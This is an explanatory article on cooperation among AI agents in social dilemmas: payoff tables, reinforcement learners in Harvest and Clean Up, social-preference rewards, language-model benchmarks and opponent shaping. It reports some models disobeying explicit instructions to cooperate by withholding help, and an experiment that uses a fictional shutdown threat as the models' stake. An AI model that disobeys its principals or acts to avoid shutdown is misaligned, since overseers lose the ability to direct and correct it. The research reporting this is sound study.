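# Cooperation and defection among interacting AI agents in social dilemmas

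## What a social dilemma is and what it means for an AI agent to cooperate

In a social dilemma, each party does better by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Cooperating means giving up some personal gain to benefit the group, and defecting means benefiting oneself while making the group worse off. Social scientists and biologists have studied such situations for decades, mostly through small games with fixed payoffs. AI researchers have adopted these games because software agents that trade, negotiate or divide up work for different owners will face the same conflict, and may not handle it as people do.

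### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players who choose at the same time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, uses the following payoffs for it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player whose choices are listed on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
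| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns one point more in both cases, so a player who wants points doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. If a player cooperates with probability *p* and the partner with probability *q*, the player can expect 1 + 2*q* − *p* points. A player loses one point by cooperating and gains two if the partner cooperates, but controls only their own choice.

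An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could defect and get 3 points instead of 2. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and here the two players get a total of 2 points when they could have had 4 by cooperating.

All this holds for a game played once. If the players may meet again, defecting now can lose a player points later. Under direct reciprocity, players treat a partner according to how that partner has treated them. Under indirect reciprocity, they go by how the partner has treated others, so a defection can have consequences even with players it did not harm. Either can make cooperation worthwhile for a player who cares only about points.

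### Public goods and shared resources

The usual model for more than two players is the public goods game. Four players each start with 10 points and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 40 becomes 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pool of 30 becomes 48 and each player receives 12. The contributors end with 12, while the free rider, who kept the original 10, ends with 22.

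Players are tempted to keep their points because each point contributed to the pool grows to 1.6, but the contributor gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.4. The other 1.2 goes to the rest of the group. Tewolde and colleagues give the general rule that the multiplier must be larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players. Below that range, the group would lose points by contributing, and above it, contributors would get back more than they put in, so there would be no dilemma.

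A social dilemma can also arise when players take from a shared resource that they can overuse, rather than contribute to one. For example, suppose five anglers share a pond of 100 fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to the pond's limit of 100. If each takes 10, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 and the fishing can continue indefinitely, but if each takes 20, no fish are left. An angler who leaves one more fish in the water can expect only 0.4 of a fish in return, because it becomes two fish shared among five people. As in the public goods game, the angler gives up more than they get back, but here the return is also delayed. Ecologists and economists call this the tragedy of the commons, and many of the simulated environments used to train AI agents are versions of it.

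### Greed and fear

A player may defect to gain from exploiting someone who cooperates, or to avoid the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call the first difference in payoff greed and the second fear, and state explicitly that they do not mean feelings. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 3 − 2 = 1 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In the public goods example, both are 6 points.

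They need not go together. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a definition that requires only one of the two. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection, it must beat being exploited, and it must beat taking turns at exploiting each other; beyond that, either greed or fear must be positive. Two further games then qualify, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give them:

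| Game | Defect on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Chicken has greed without fear. Suppose two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, each with a shovel. Each would prefer that the other dig, but would dig alone rather than spend the night there. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018). The stag hunt has fear without greed. Two hunters together can catch a stag, which is the best result for both, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, so one who doubts the other will settle for smaller prey.

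The distinction between greed and fear matters for remedies, because a guarantee against being exploited removes fear but not greed. It also matters for reading experiments, since two games can both be called a "prisoner's dilemma" and mix the motives differently. In the standard theory of the one-shot game, the mix makes no difference, because defection dominates however large each motive is. Kitts and colleagues found that when players in a network copied whichever neighbour scored best, greed and fear had strong and quite different effects on how far cooperation spread. Of the studies of human players they review, several found people more sensitive to greed than to fear, and others found that either can undermine cooperation.

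### Coordination, altruism and obedience

Cooperation is easy to confuse with related concepts. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) uses the word for any action that supports a joint outcome, including coordination. This broad usage suits a survey of the field, but it groups together cases that need different explanations.

The stag hunt is a coordination problem. The players' interests agree, and a hunter who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect. The hunters lack only that assurance, and a phone call might provide it. A call would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each player would still gain by breaking any agreement. The stag hunt is not a social dilemma under the strict definition, which requires that a player always does better by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues use the stag hunt as a baseline for comparison. Two of their models, GPT-4o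 and GPT-5.2, regularly failed to settle on the stag, but such a failure doesn't show whether a model is selfish.

Cooperation is an action that can have motives other than altruism, which is concern for another's welfare for its own sake. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, imagine a model that gives up credits so that another model earns more. They argue that this alone does not establish altruism, because the model may expect repayment or expect the other to spend the credits on a goal they share. One test they propose is to vary whether the partner will learn of the choice. If the model gives less when the partner will never know, its generosity was at least partly motivated by an expected return.

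Tewolde and colleagues instruct every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defects is obeying its instructions, and its defection doesn't show what it would do without them. In the experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models disobeyed by withholding help, even though the researchers had explicitly told them to cooperate and they lost nothing by helping.

In a social dilemma, the group that benefits from cooperation consists only of the players. When their cooperation harms outsiders, it is usually called collusion.

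### Two kinds of agent

Nearly all the experiments use one of two kinds of agent. The first, a reinforcement learner, learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that links each state to an action. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), each agent has only one adjustable number, θ, and cooperates with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ). It cooperates half the time at θ = 0, about 88% of the time at θ = 2, and about 12% at θ = −2. Across 4,000 games, the learning rule moves θ in whichever direction seems to bring more reward.

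Leibo and colleagues train larger learners that work on the same principle. Each has a neural network that takes in a picture of part of a simulated world and estimates the reward that will follow each of eight possible actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one in case it brings more reward. At the outset, nothing in the agent represents a partner or fairness, and the other agent is just a moving part of its surroundings.

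A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the agent as this model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that writes the prompt, reads the reply, carries out the action and puts the result into the next prompt. In the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, the prompt explains the rules in plain words and calls the two actions A0 and A1 to avoid revealing which famous game it is. The model replies with percentages, and the harness uses them as probabilities to pick an action at random. The model itself does not change between rounds, and its only record of a partner's earlier actions is the text the harness puts in the prompt.

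A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the game and may need thousands or millions of steps to learn how to play. A language model can play at once, but its training data probably included a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why language models do best at that game.

### What a payoff is to an agent

Game theory assumes that a payoff captures everything a player cares about, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that their games would not be dilemmas without this assumption. For example, if a player in the prisoner's dilemma values her partner's points as highly as her own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to her, an outcome where exactly one player defects is worth 3, and mutual defection is worth 2. She then does better by cooperating whatever her partner does, so she no longer faces a dilemma.

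The assumption holds more or less by construction for a reinforcement learner. The payoff is the reward, the learning rule makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and changing the reward changes the game. A language-model agent's payoff, by contrast, is a few words in a prompt. The model cannot spend the points and usually retains no record of them after the session ends.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same constant, using ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling leaves the relative payoffs unchanged, so an agent guided only by the payoffs would play the same way at every scale, but none of the five models did. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its choices at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged only from 37% to 45%. Human cooperation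 also changes with the stakes, usually modestly, but a larger sum is worth more to a person, whereas a penalty of 6,000 has no more consequence for the model than one of 0.06.

The wording around the payoffs also affects cooperation, sometimes in odd ways. Han and colleagues gave each agent a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. The game was framed as a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, but we can't tell from the experiment. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only how they wrote the persona, keeping its substance and the payoffs the same. Cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98% to 23%. For DeepSeek, the largest such difference was under 8 percentage points.

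Points in a prompt can affect how a language model plays. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their points, the recent ones almost always defected in the single game, and mostly gave their own payoff as the reason. Points seem to work as part of an instruction, which a model follows more or less closely depending on the rest of the text. Perrault and Wilder say it is unclear whether the model wants anything that the points represent. They note that researchers can't pay a model as they would a human subject, or be sure that it would want the money. They suggest relying on the model's willingness to play a role, training a model to value an invented currency, or offering tasks that models appear to prefer. Their own experiment uses role-play with higher stakes. Each model pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and the platform shuts down any model whose balance falls below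 zero. Avoiding shutdown is a more plausible thing for a model to care about than points alone, but the shutdown is still fictional and described only in the prompt.

### Three meanings of "identity"

Whether an agent cooperates may depend on who its partner is, and "who" can mean at least three things.

The first is identifiability, which means that agents can tell individuals apart and link each to its past conduct. Both kinds of reciprocity need it, since nobody can repay a favour without knowing whom to repay. People can usually be identified by face and name, but it is less clear what an AI agent's record should attach to. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen running instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The problem gets worse when someone copies an agent that already has a record, because either copy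 could claim the record or disown it. Perrault and Wilder add that a reputation restrains an agent only if the agent cares what happens to its future continuations.

A group label is a visible mark of membership, such as a team colour or the name of a model's maker, that does not indicate how the individual behaves. In-group favouritism is treating members of one's own group better than members of another because of such a mark. A label can also reduce the cooperation that a cooperative agent receives. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a 2019 experiment in which a bot that behaved cooperatively was worse at getting cooperation in return when it was disclosed to be a bot.

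The third meaning, being the same model as one's partner, has no close human counterpart. Two copies of a model are likely to reason alike, and an agent that knows this might expect its partner to choose as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, that would leave only mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1. What counts as "the same" is disputed. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares the view that an AI's identity lies in the single running instance with the view that it lies in a character that the underlying model sustains across many instances. One objection to the second view is that those instances share no memories and can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time.

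An experiment can easily change more than one of these at a time. Telling an agent that its partner is "another instance of your own model" reveals that the two share a model and also gives them a group label. To separate them, a researcher could number the copies and keep a record for each, assign the copies arbitrary colours, or replace the partner's underlying model without announcing it.

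## Why reinforcement learners defect, and what rewards for others' welfare change

A reinforcement learner starts with no preference for cooperation or defection, but in the prisoner's dilemma it learns to defect. A short calculation shows why. It also shows that the same learning process can lead to cooperation if the designer adds a term for the other players' welfare to the reward.

### The slope of the payoff

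In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent can expect 1 + 2*q* − *p* points, where *p* is its own probability of cooperating and *q* its partner's. An agent that cooperates 10 percentage points more often therefore loses 0.1 points per game, however often its partner cooperates. Luck can mislead a learner for a while, but on average it gets more reward by cooperating less, so it reduces *p* until it hardly ever cooperates.

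For learners that adjust θ, described earlier, rather than *p* itself, the slope is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.25 at θ = 0 and about −0.1 at θ = 2 or −2. An agent that nearly always cooperates will therefore still move toward defection, but slowly at first.

When two such agents learn together, both end up worse off. If each cooperates 90% of the time, each expects 1.9 points. If both drop to 80%, each gains 0.1 points from its own change and loses 0.2 from its partner's, which leaves 1.8. Each was right about the effect of its own behaviour, so the pair can keep cooperating less until each expects only 1 point.

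The calculation holds the partner's cooperation, *q*, fixed. If *q* responded to the agent's own cooperation, *p*, the slope would be −1 + 2 × (change in *q* per unit change in *p*). Cooperating more would then raise the agent's reward if the partner matched more than half of the increase. Some learning methods anticipate this response, but independent learners ignore it. Leibo and colleagues call learners independent when each treats the other as part of its environment and doesn't reason about how the other learns.

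For other games, the slope is −[*q* × greed + (1 − *q*) × fear]. In the stag hunt, where greed is −1 and fear is 1, this equals 2*q* − 1. Two independent learners that each start by hunting the stag more than half the time will therefore learn to cooperate without any help. In the prisoner's dilemma, no starting point leads them to cooperate.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

An agent overfishes a pond through many small acts rather than a single choice to defect. It has to learn how to fish as well as how much. Researchers represent such situations as Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, such as every possible arrangement of agents and fish, and a set of actions for each player. After all players act, a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives each player's reward. Each player usually observes only part of the state.

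Each agent learns a policy π(*a* | *o*), the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*. It tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is its reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Sparing a resource for the distant future therefore adds almost nothing to the sum the agent is maximising.

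The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with a single state. A Markov game with more states is a sequential social dilemma if some of its policies count as cooperating, others count as defecting, and their long-run payoffs satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma. Policies in these games can be more or less cooperative, so researchers have to choose how cooperative a policy must be to count as cooperating.

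Four simulated worlds appear again and again in this research. All are grids on which agents move, turn and act.

| World | Source of reward | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Apples that return after a fixed delay | Collecting apples peacefully | Firing a beam at the rival to remove it for a while |
| Wolfpack | Catching prey | Hunting close together | Hunting alone |
| Harvest | Apples that regrow only near other apples | Leaving some apples in each patch | Stripping a patch |
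| Clean Up | Apples that grow only if a river is clean enough | Leaving the orchard to clean the river | Staying in the orchard to eat |

In Wolfpack, every wolf near the prey when it is captured gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there. In one version of Harvest, an empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5% chance per step of growing a new one, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. It takes 200 with one apple nearby, and with none the spot stays bare until the game restarts. Clean Up begins with the river so polluted that no apples grow. One agent has to clean it before any agent can eat, and gets no reward for cleaning.

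### Scarcity, aggression and collapse

Leibo and colleagues introduced Gathering and Wolfpack in 2017, with two learners in each. In Gathering, they varied how quickly apples returned and how long a hit removed a player from the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and much less where apples were plentiful. Firing gives no reward directly and takes time away from collecting apples, so it benefits an agent only if the rival's absence leaves it more apples to collect. When apples return faster than one agent can pick them up, removing the rival does not provide that benefit.

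To check that these worlds were social dilemmas, the researchers sorted the trained agents into more and less aggressive ones, paired them in every combination, and put their average scores into a two-by-two payoff table. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and Wolfpack also produced some. Yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming at a moving rival, and less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together. The payoff table alone could not have predicted this difference.

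In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied larger groups in a forerunner of Harvest. An agent alone on the map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups did not do so at first. In the first of three phases, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. In the second, they harvested efficiently and the apples ran out about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

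After about 1,500 episodes, apple yields recovered to slightly above their original level because the agents had learned to fight, not because they had learned restraint. They tagged each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. In a similar experiment without the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable. When only one agent out of twelve could tag, it drove the others from part of the map and harvested that territory sustainably.

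### The Schelling diagram

A two-by-two table can't describe a dilemma with five or twelve players. Researchers use a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots one player's payoff from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. For the four-player public goods game described earlier, these are the values on its two lines:

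| Other cooperators | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

The defection line is always 6 points above the cooperation line, so each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. But everyone would prefer full cooperation to full defection, because the cooperation line ends at 16 points and the defection line begins at 10. The gap between the lines is called fear at the left end and greed at the right. If the lines crossed, the best choice would depend on how many others cooperated.

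In simulated worlds, researchers have to estimate these lines by experiment. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, the 2018 study by Edward Hughes and colleagues that introduced Clean Up, created defectors in that world by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. The resulting diagrams confirmed that both worlds are social dilemmas. Perolat and colleagues drew a diagram for the choice between tagging and not tagging. Late in training, tagging earned an agent more reward however many others tagged, but the group would have collected the most with seven members not tagging.

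### Adding others' welfare to the reward

A social preference is a term in an agent's reward that depends on how other agents are doing. Much of the work uses two kinds, both from research on people.

The first is inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If player *i* receives *r*ᵢ and there are *N* players, its utility is

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

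where both sums run over the other players *j*. The number α sets the penalty for being behind others, and β the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two as simplified models of envy and guilt.

The second is social value orientation, which fixes how much the others' outcomes count relative to one's own by means of an angle φ:

*U*ᵢ = cos φ × *r*ᵢ + sin φ × (average reward of the others)

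The agent is selfish at φ = 0° and gives its own and others' rewards equal weight at 45°. The table applies each preference to the prisoner's dilemma, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 for inequity aversion and φ = 45° for social value orientation.

| Outcome for the agent | Points (agent, partner) | Inequity aversion | Social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
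| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0, 3 | −3 | 2.1 |

With social value orientation, an agent whose angle φ is above about 27° does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, because the slope in *p*, 2 sin φ − cos φ, is then positive. Learning therefore leads it to cooperate even with a partner that always defects.

Inequity aversion turns the game into a stag hunt. Exploiting a cooperator is no longer worthwhile, but being exploited is worse than before, so greed falls to −0.5 while fear rises to 4. The slope is 4.5*q* − 4, which is positive only if the partner cooperates more than 89% of the time. Two such agents will keep cooperating if they already do, but they will learn to defect if they start from random play.

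### Guilt in Clean Up, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues gave inequity aversion to groups of five learners. The agents compared running totals of their rewards, with older rewards gradually fading. Because rewards arrive at different times, comparing them at each step would have made any agent that had just eaten an apple seem better off than the rest. Each agent could also fine another, which took 1 point from itself and 50 from the target.

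Guilt worked better in Clean Up. When all five agents in a group had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose well above that of selfish learners. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, since this produces apples for others. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples from running out, because it fined agents that took too much. The group lost much of its reward to these fines, much as people do in laboratory games with punishment.

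In another test, delaying the penalties eliminated their benefit, which supports the paper's explanation that inequity aversion works as an early warning. The penalty comes at once, whereas the harm from stripping a patch comes hundreds of steps later and is discounted to almost nothing.

Later studies had much less success with inequity aversion. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, found that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-agent Clean Up and did poorly in Harvest. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven inequity-averse agents in Harvest, and the group's score ended far below zero because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In Clean Up, a strong guilt penalty made agents stop eating altogether. The maps, group sizes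 and penalty weights differ between studies, so these findings don't refute the 2018 result, but they show that it depends heavily on the settings.

### Who does the cleaning

A simpler remedy would be to give every agent the group's total reward, so that free riding would bring no advantage. But each agent's reward would then mostly reflect what the others did, which would make it hard to learn from. The total would also be the same whichever agent did the work that brings no direct reward.

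The second problem appears in every study that has looked for it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, 2022) trained pairs of agents in Clean Up on their shared average reward, and in all ten runs one agent cleaned while the other ate apples. Kim and Sycara saw the same division in groups of four. In the five-agent groups of Mohamed and colleagues, the most productive agents were purely benevolent, meaning they gained whenever the others' average rose. They collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

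One solution is to make a reward count more when it goes to an agent that has little. Wei and colleagues combine an agent's own return *x* and its partner's return *y* as (*ax*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *a* is the weight on itself. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. With *a* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, four apples are worth 2 if the agents share them equally but only 1 if one agent takes them all. With this reward, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, and the pair's total was about 70% higher than with the shared average. The weight on the partner mainly increased the amount of cleaning, while ρ mainly affected how evenly the agents divided the work.

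Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use logarithms for the same purpose. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus α times the sum of the others' logarithms (this α is not the envy penalty). On a logarithmic scale, going from one apple to two is worth about seven times as much as going from ten to eleven, so the objective gives great weight to an agent that cleans and never eats. With seven agents in Clean Up and α = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when all maximised the plain sum of returns. Under the plain sum, only two of the seven learned to harvest. The best results came at α = 0.7, when agents still favoured themselves slightly.

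Xu and colleagues also derive how much altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma. α must be at least (log *T* − log *R*)/(log *R* − log *S*), where *T* is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The formula needs positive payoffs, so it doesn't work for the usual 3, 2, 1, 0. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.26, and adding 10 gives 0.44. Adding a constant doesn't change the players' incentives in the original game, so the threshold partly depends on where the designer set zero.

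These studies differ on whether fairness reduces how much a group collects. Xu and colleagues found that it tripled the harvest, but their agents trained for only 300,000 steps, which may have been too few for the plain sum to work. Mohamed and colleagues trained their agents for 5 million steps, and the fairest groups collected about 12% less than the most productive ones. In Kim and Sycara's Clean Up, fairness made little difference to the average.

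Kim and Sycara keep the rewards unchanged but modify the learning step. Each agent calculates one direction that would raise its own return and another that would raise the group's average return. If the two conflict, the agent takes the direction that favours whichever return is currently lower and removes the part that would reduce the other. In the prisoner's dilemma with a single adjustable *p*, the agent would not move, because its own slope is −1 and the group's is +0.5, so removing the conflicting part would remove the whole step. The method depends on the agent having many adjustable numbers, so that some combination of changes to them can serve both goals.

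### Caring without seeing others' rewards

All these methods give an agent access to the other agents' rewards. That is easy in a simulation, but rival car manufacturers would have no reason to share their cars' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues' agents don't need this information. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions. This gives an estimate of the reward it would have received in the other's place, which it uses in an ordinary social preference.

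One test was the Escape Room, in which at least three of five agents must give up 1 point each to pull a lever so that those at the door can earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17, and selfish learners score 0 because they never learn to pull the lever. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the real rewards.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards did better than those with real rewards. Each of the five collected about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. These agents also took into account what each agent could expect to earn next, so they didn't mistake a cleaner for someone falling behind. The agents with real rewards lacked this addition, and it probably explains the difference, rather than the estimates themselves. But the addition backfired when agents could see only the part of the map around them,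 and cooperation collapsed. Purely benevolent agents kept cooperating with the same limited view, as long as the estimates affected only how strongly each action was reinforced and not the reward itself.

During training, the method still requires each agent to receive everything the others observe and do. A manufacturer that refuses to disclose its car's objectives may be just as unwilling to share the car's camera feed.

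### Moral rewards for language models

Developers can use the same approach on language models, which can also be trained by reinforcement learning. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian version of the reward added the two players' points together. A deontological version, which judged the action by a rule, penalised the model for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated.

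Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating always adds a point, even with a partner who never cooperates. The deontological penalty applies only when the partner has cooperated, so it gives no reason to keep cooperating with a defector.

Moral fine-tuning also worked on a model that had first learned to play selfishly. When the models were tested on other two-player games, including the stag hunt and chicken, some of the moral strategies carried over. Such tests matter because a model could earn the reward in training just by learning to output one particular word. But these games closely resemble the training game, with two players and two actions each, so the results don't show whether the model would clean a river or keep a bargain.

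A designer can also give a language model a social goal without retraining it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) had models write programs to control ten agents in Clean Up and improve them over several attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs scored 54% higher when it was given measures of equality and sustainability as well as the average reward than when it was given the average alone. The average doesn't show whether too few or too many agents are cleaning.

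In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a second model redesigned the instructions and tools given to the program writer. Every run introduced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a cleaning rota, when the goal was to maximize the return of the worst-off agent, but none did when the goal was to maximize the total return. For Gemini, the fairer programs reduced the group's output by only about 1%. However, one program controlled all the agents, so none could defect independently, and Gallego therefore calls the results solutions to a coordination problem.

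### Exploitation, and who would install kindness

The main objection to social preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a selfish learner, an agent with a social value orientation of 45° will learn to cooperate while the other learns to defect, leaving it with 0 points and its partner with 3. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and that guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it. Most later experiments give every agent the same preference, so they can't show how agents with social preferences fare among selfish ones.

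This puts the makers of agents in a prisoner's dilemma of their own if they care only about the points their agents earn. Suppose two companies each choose between a kind agent and a selfish one, where choosing the kind agent is the cooperative move. Two kind agents earn 2 each, two selfish agents earn 1 each, and a selfish agent earns 3 against a kind one.

Often a single party controls all the agents, as when a company runs its own fleet of warehouse robots. It can then give them whatever preference works best for the group, because there are no outsiders to exploit them. Kim and Sycara's guarantee of fairness likewise assumes that every agent uses their method. If the agents have different owners, a regulator or an industry standard would have to set the preference, and someone would have to check that the owners complied.

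The other response is to make an agent's kindness depend on how the other agent behaves. The deontological reward does this, and so does inequity aversion with a large enough α. The agent in the table above loses 3 points of utility by cooperating with a defector, so it learns to defect as well. In Harvest, one envious agent could restrain four selfish ones by fining them. This is a better choice for developers who expect their agents to meet selfish ones, but the fines consumed much of the harvest, and the envious agents of Mohamed and colleagues sometimes fired at each other.

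Conditional kindness also requires an agent to know who did what. In the commons that Perolat and colleagues built, every other agent appeared the same shade of red, so an agent could not tell which one had stripped a patch. Later experiments in Clean Up, with people as well as artificial agents, made individuals recognisable and gave them reputations.

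## Agents that learn to influence how others learn

An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment, so it learns to defect even when this teaches the partner to defect too. Opponent shaping, a term researchers use even when both players can gain, means learning in a way that accounts for and influences how the other agent learns. An agent that does this, called a shaper, can cooperate without any concern for its partner's welfare, because it cooperates if doing so leads the partner to act in ways that earn the shaper more points.

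### Changing a partner's incentives

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The first cooperates with probability *a* after its partner cooperates and *b* after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a fraction *q* of all rounds, the first agent cooperates in a fraction *p* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*q*. The partner's average payoff is 1 + 2*p* − *q*, which changes with *q* at a rate of 2(*a* − *b*) − 1. The partner will learn to cooperate if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half, and to defect otherwise. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and the rate is +1.

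An independent learner, which takes *q* as fixed, has no reason to move toward tit-for-tat and lowers both *a* and *b*.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule, LOLA for short, that adds the partner's response to the calculation. The agent looks for the change that would raise its return after the partner has taken its next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers of the agent and its partner, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected returns. The agent then changes θ₁ by

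δ × ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

An independent learner's update consists of only the first term, where δ is the step size. The second term multiplies two effects. The factor ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's behaviour. The factor ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much a change in the agent's own behaviour would alter the partner's slope, and so the direction in which the partner learns. The partner's learning step has size η.

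In the example above, θ₁ consists of *a* and *b*, and θ₂ is *q*. Let all three start at 0.5. The first term is then −0.5 for both *a* and *b*, leaving out the common factor δ. The agent would gain 2 points per unit increase in *q*, and the partner's slope rises by 2 per unit increase in *a* and falls by 2 per unit increase in *b*. The second term is therefore +4η for *a* and −4η for *b*. With η = 0.25, the total is +0.5 for *a* and −1.5 for *b*, so the agent starts to reward cooperation and punish defection. If η is below 0.125, the total for *a* is also negative, so *a* falls as well.

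Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on agents that could remember one round. Their payoffs are the ones used here minus 3, so adding 3 makes the results comparable. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 points per round and pairs of LOLA learners 1.94. The LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat. The researchers also paired different kinds of learner, with these results (the first number is the payoff to the agent listed on the left):

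| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns independently** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

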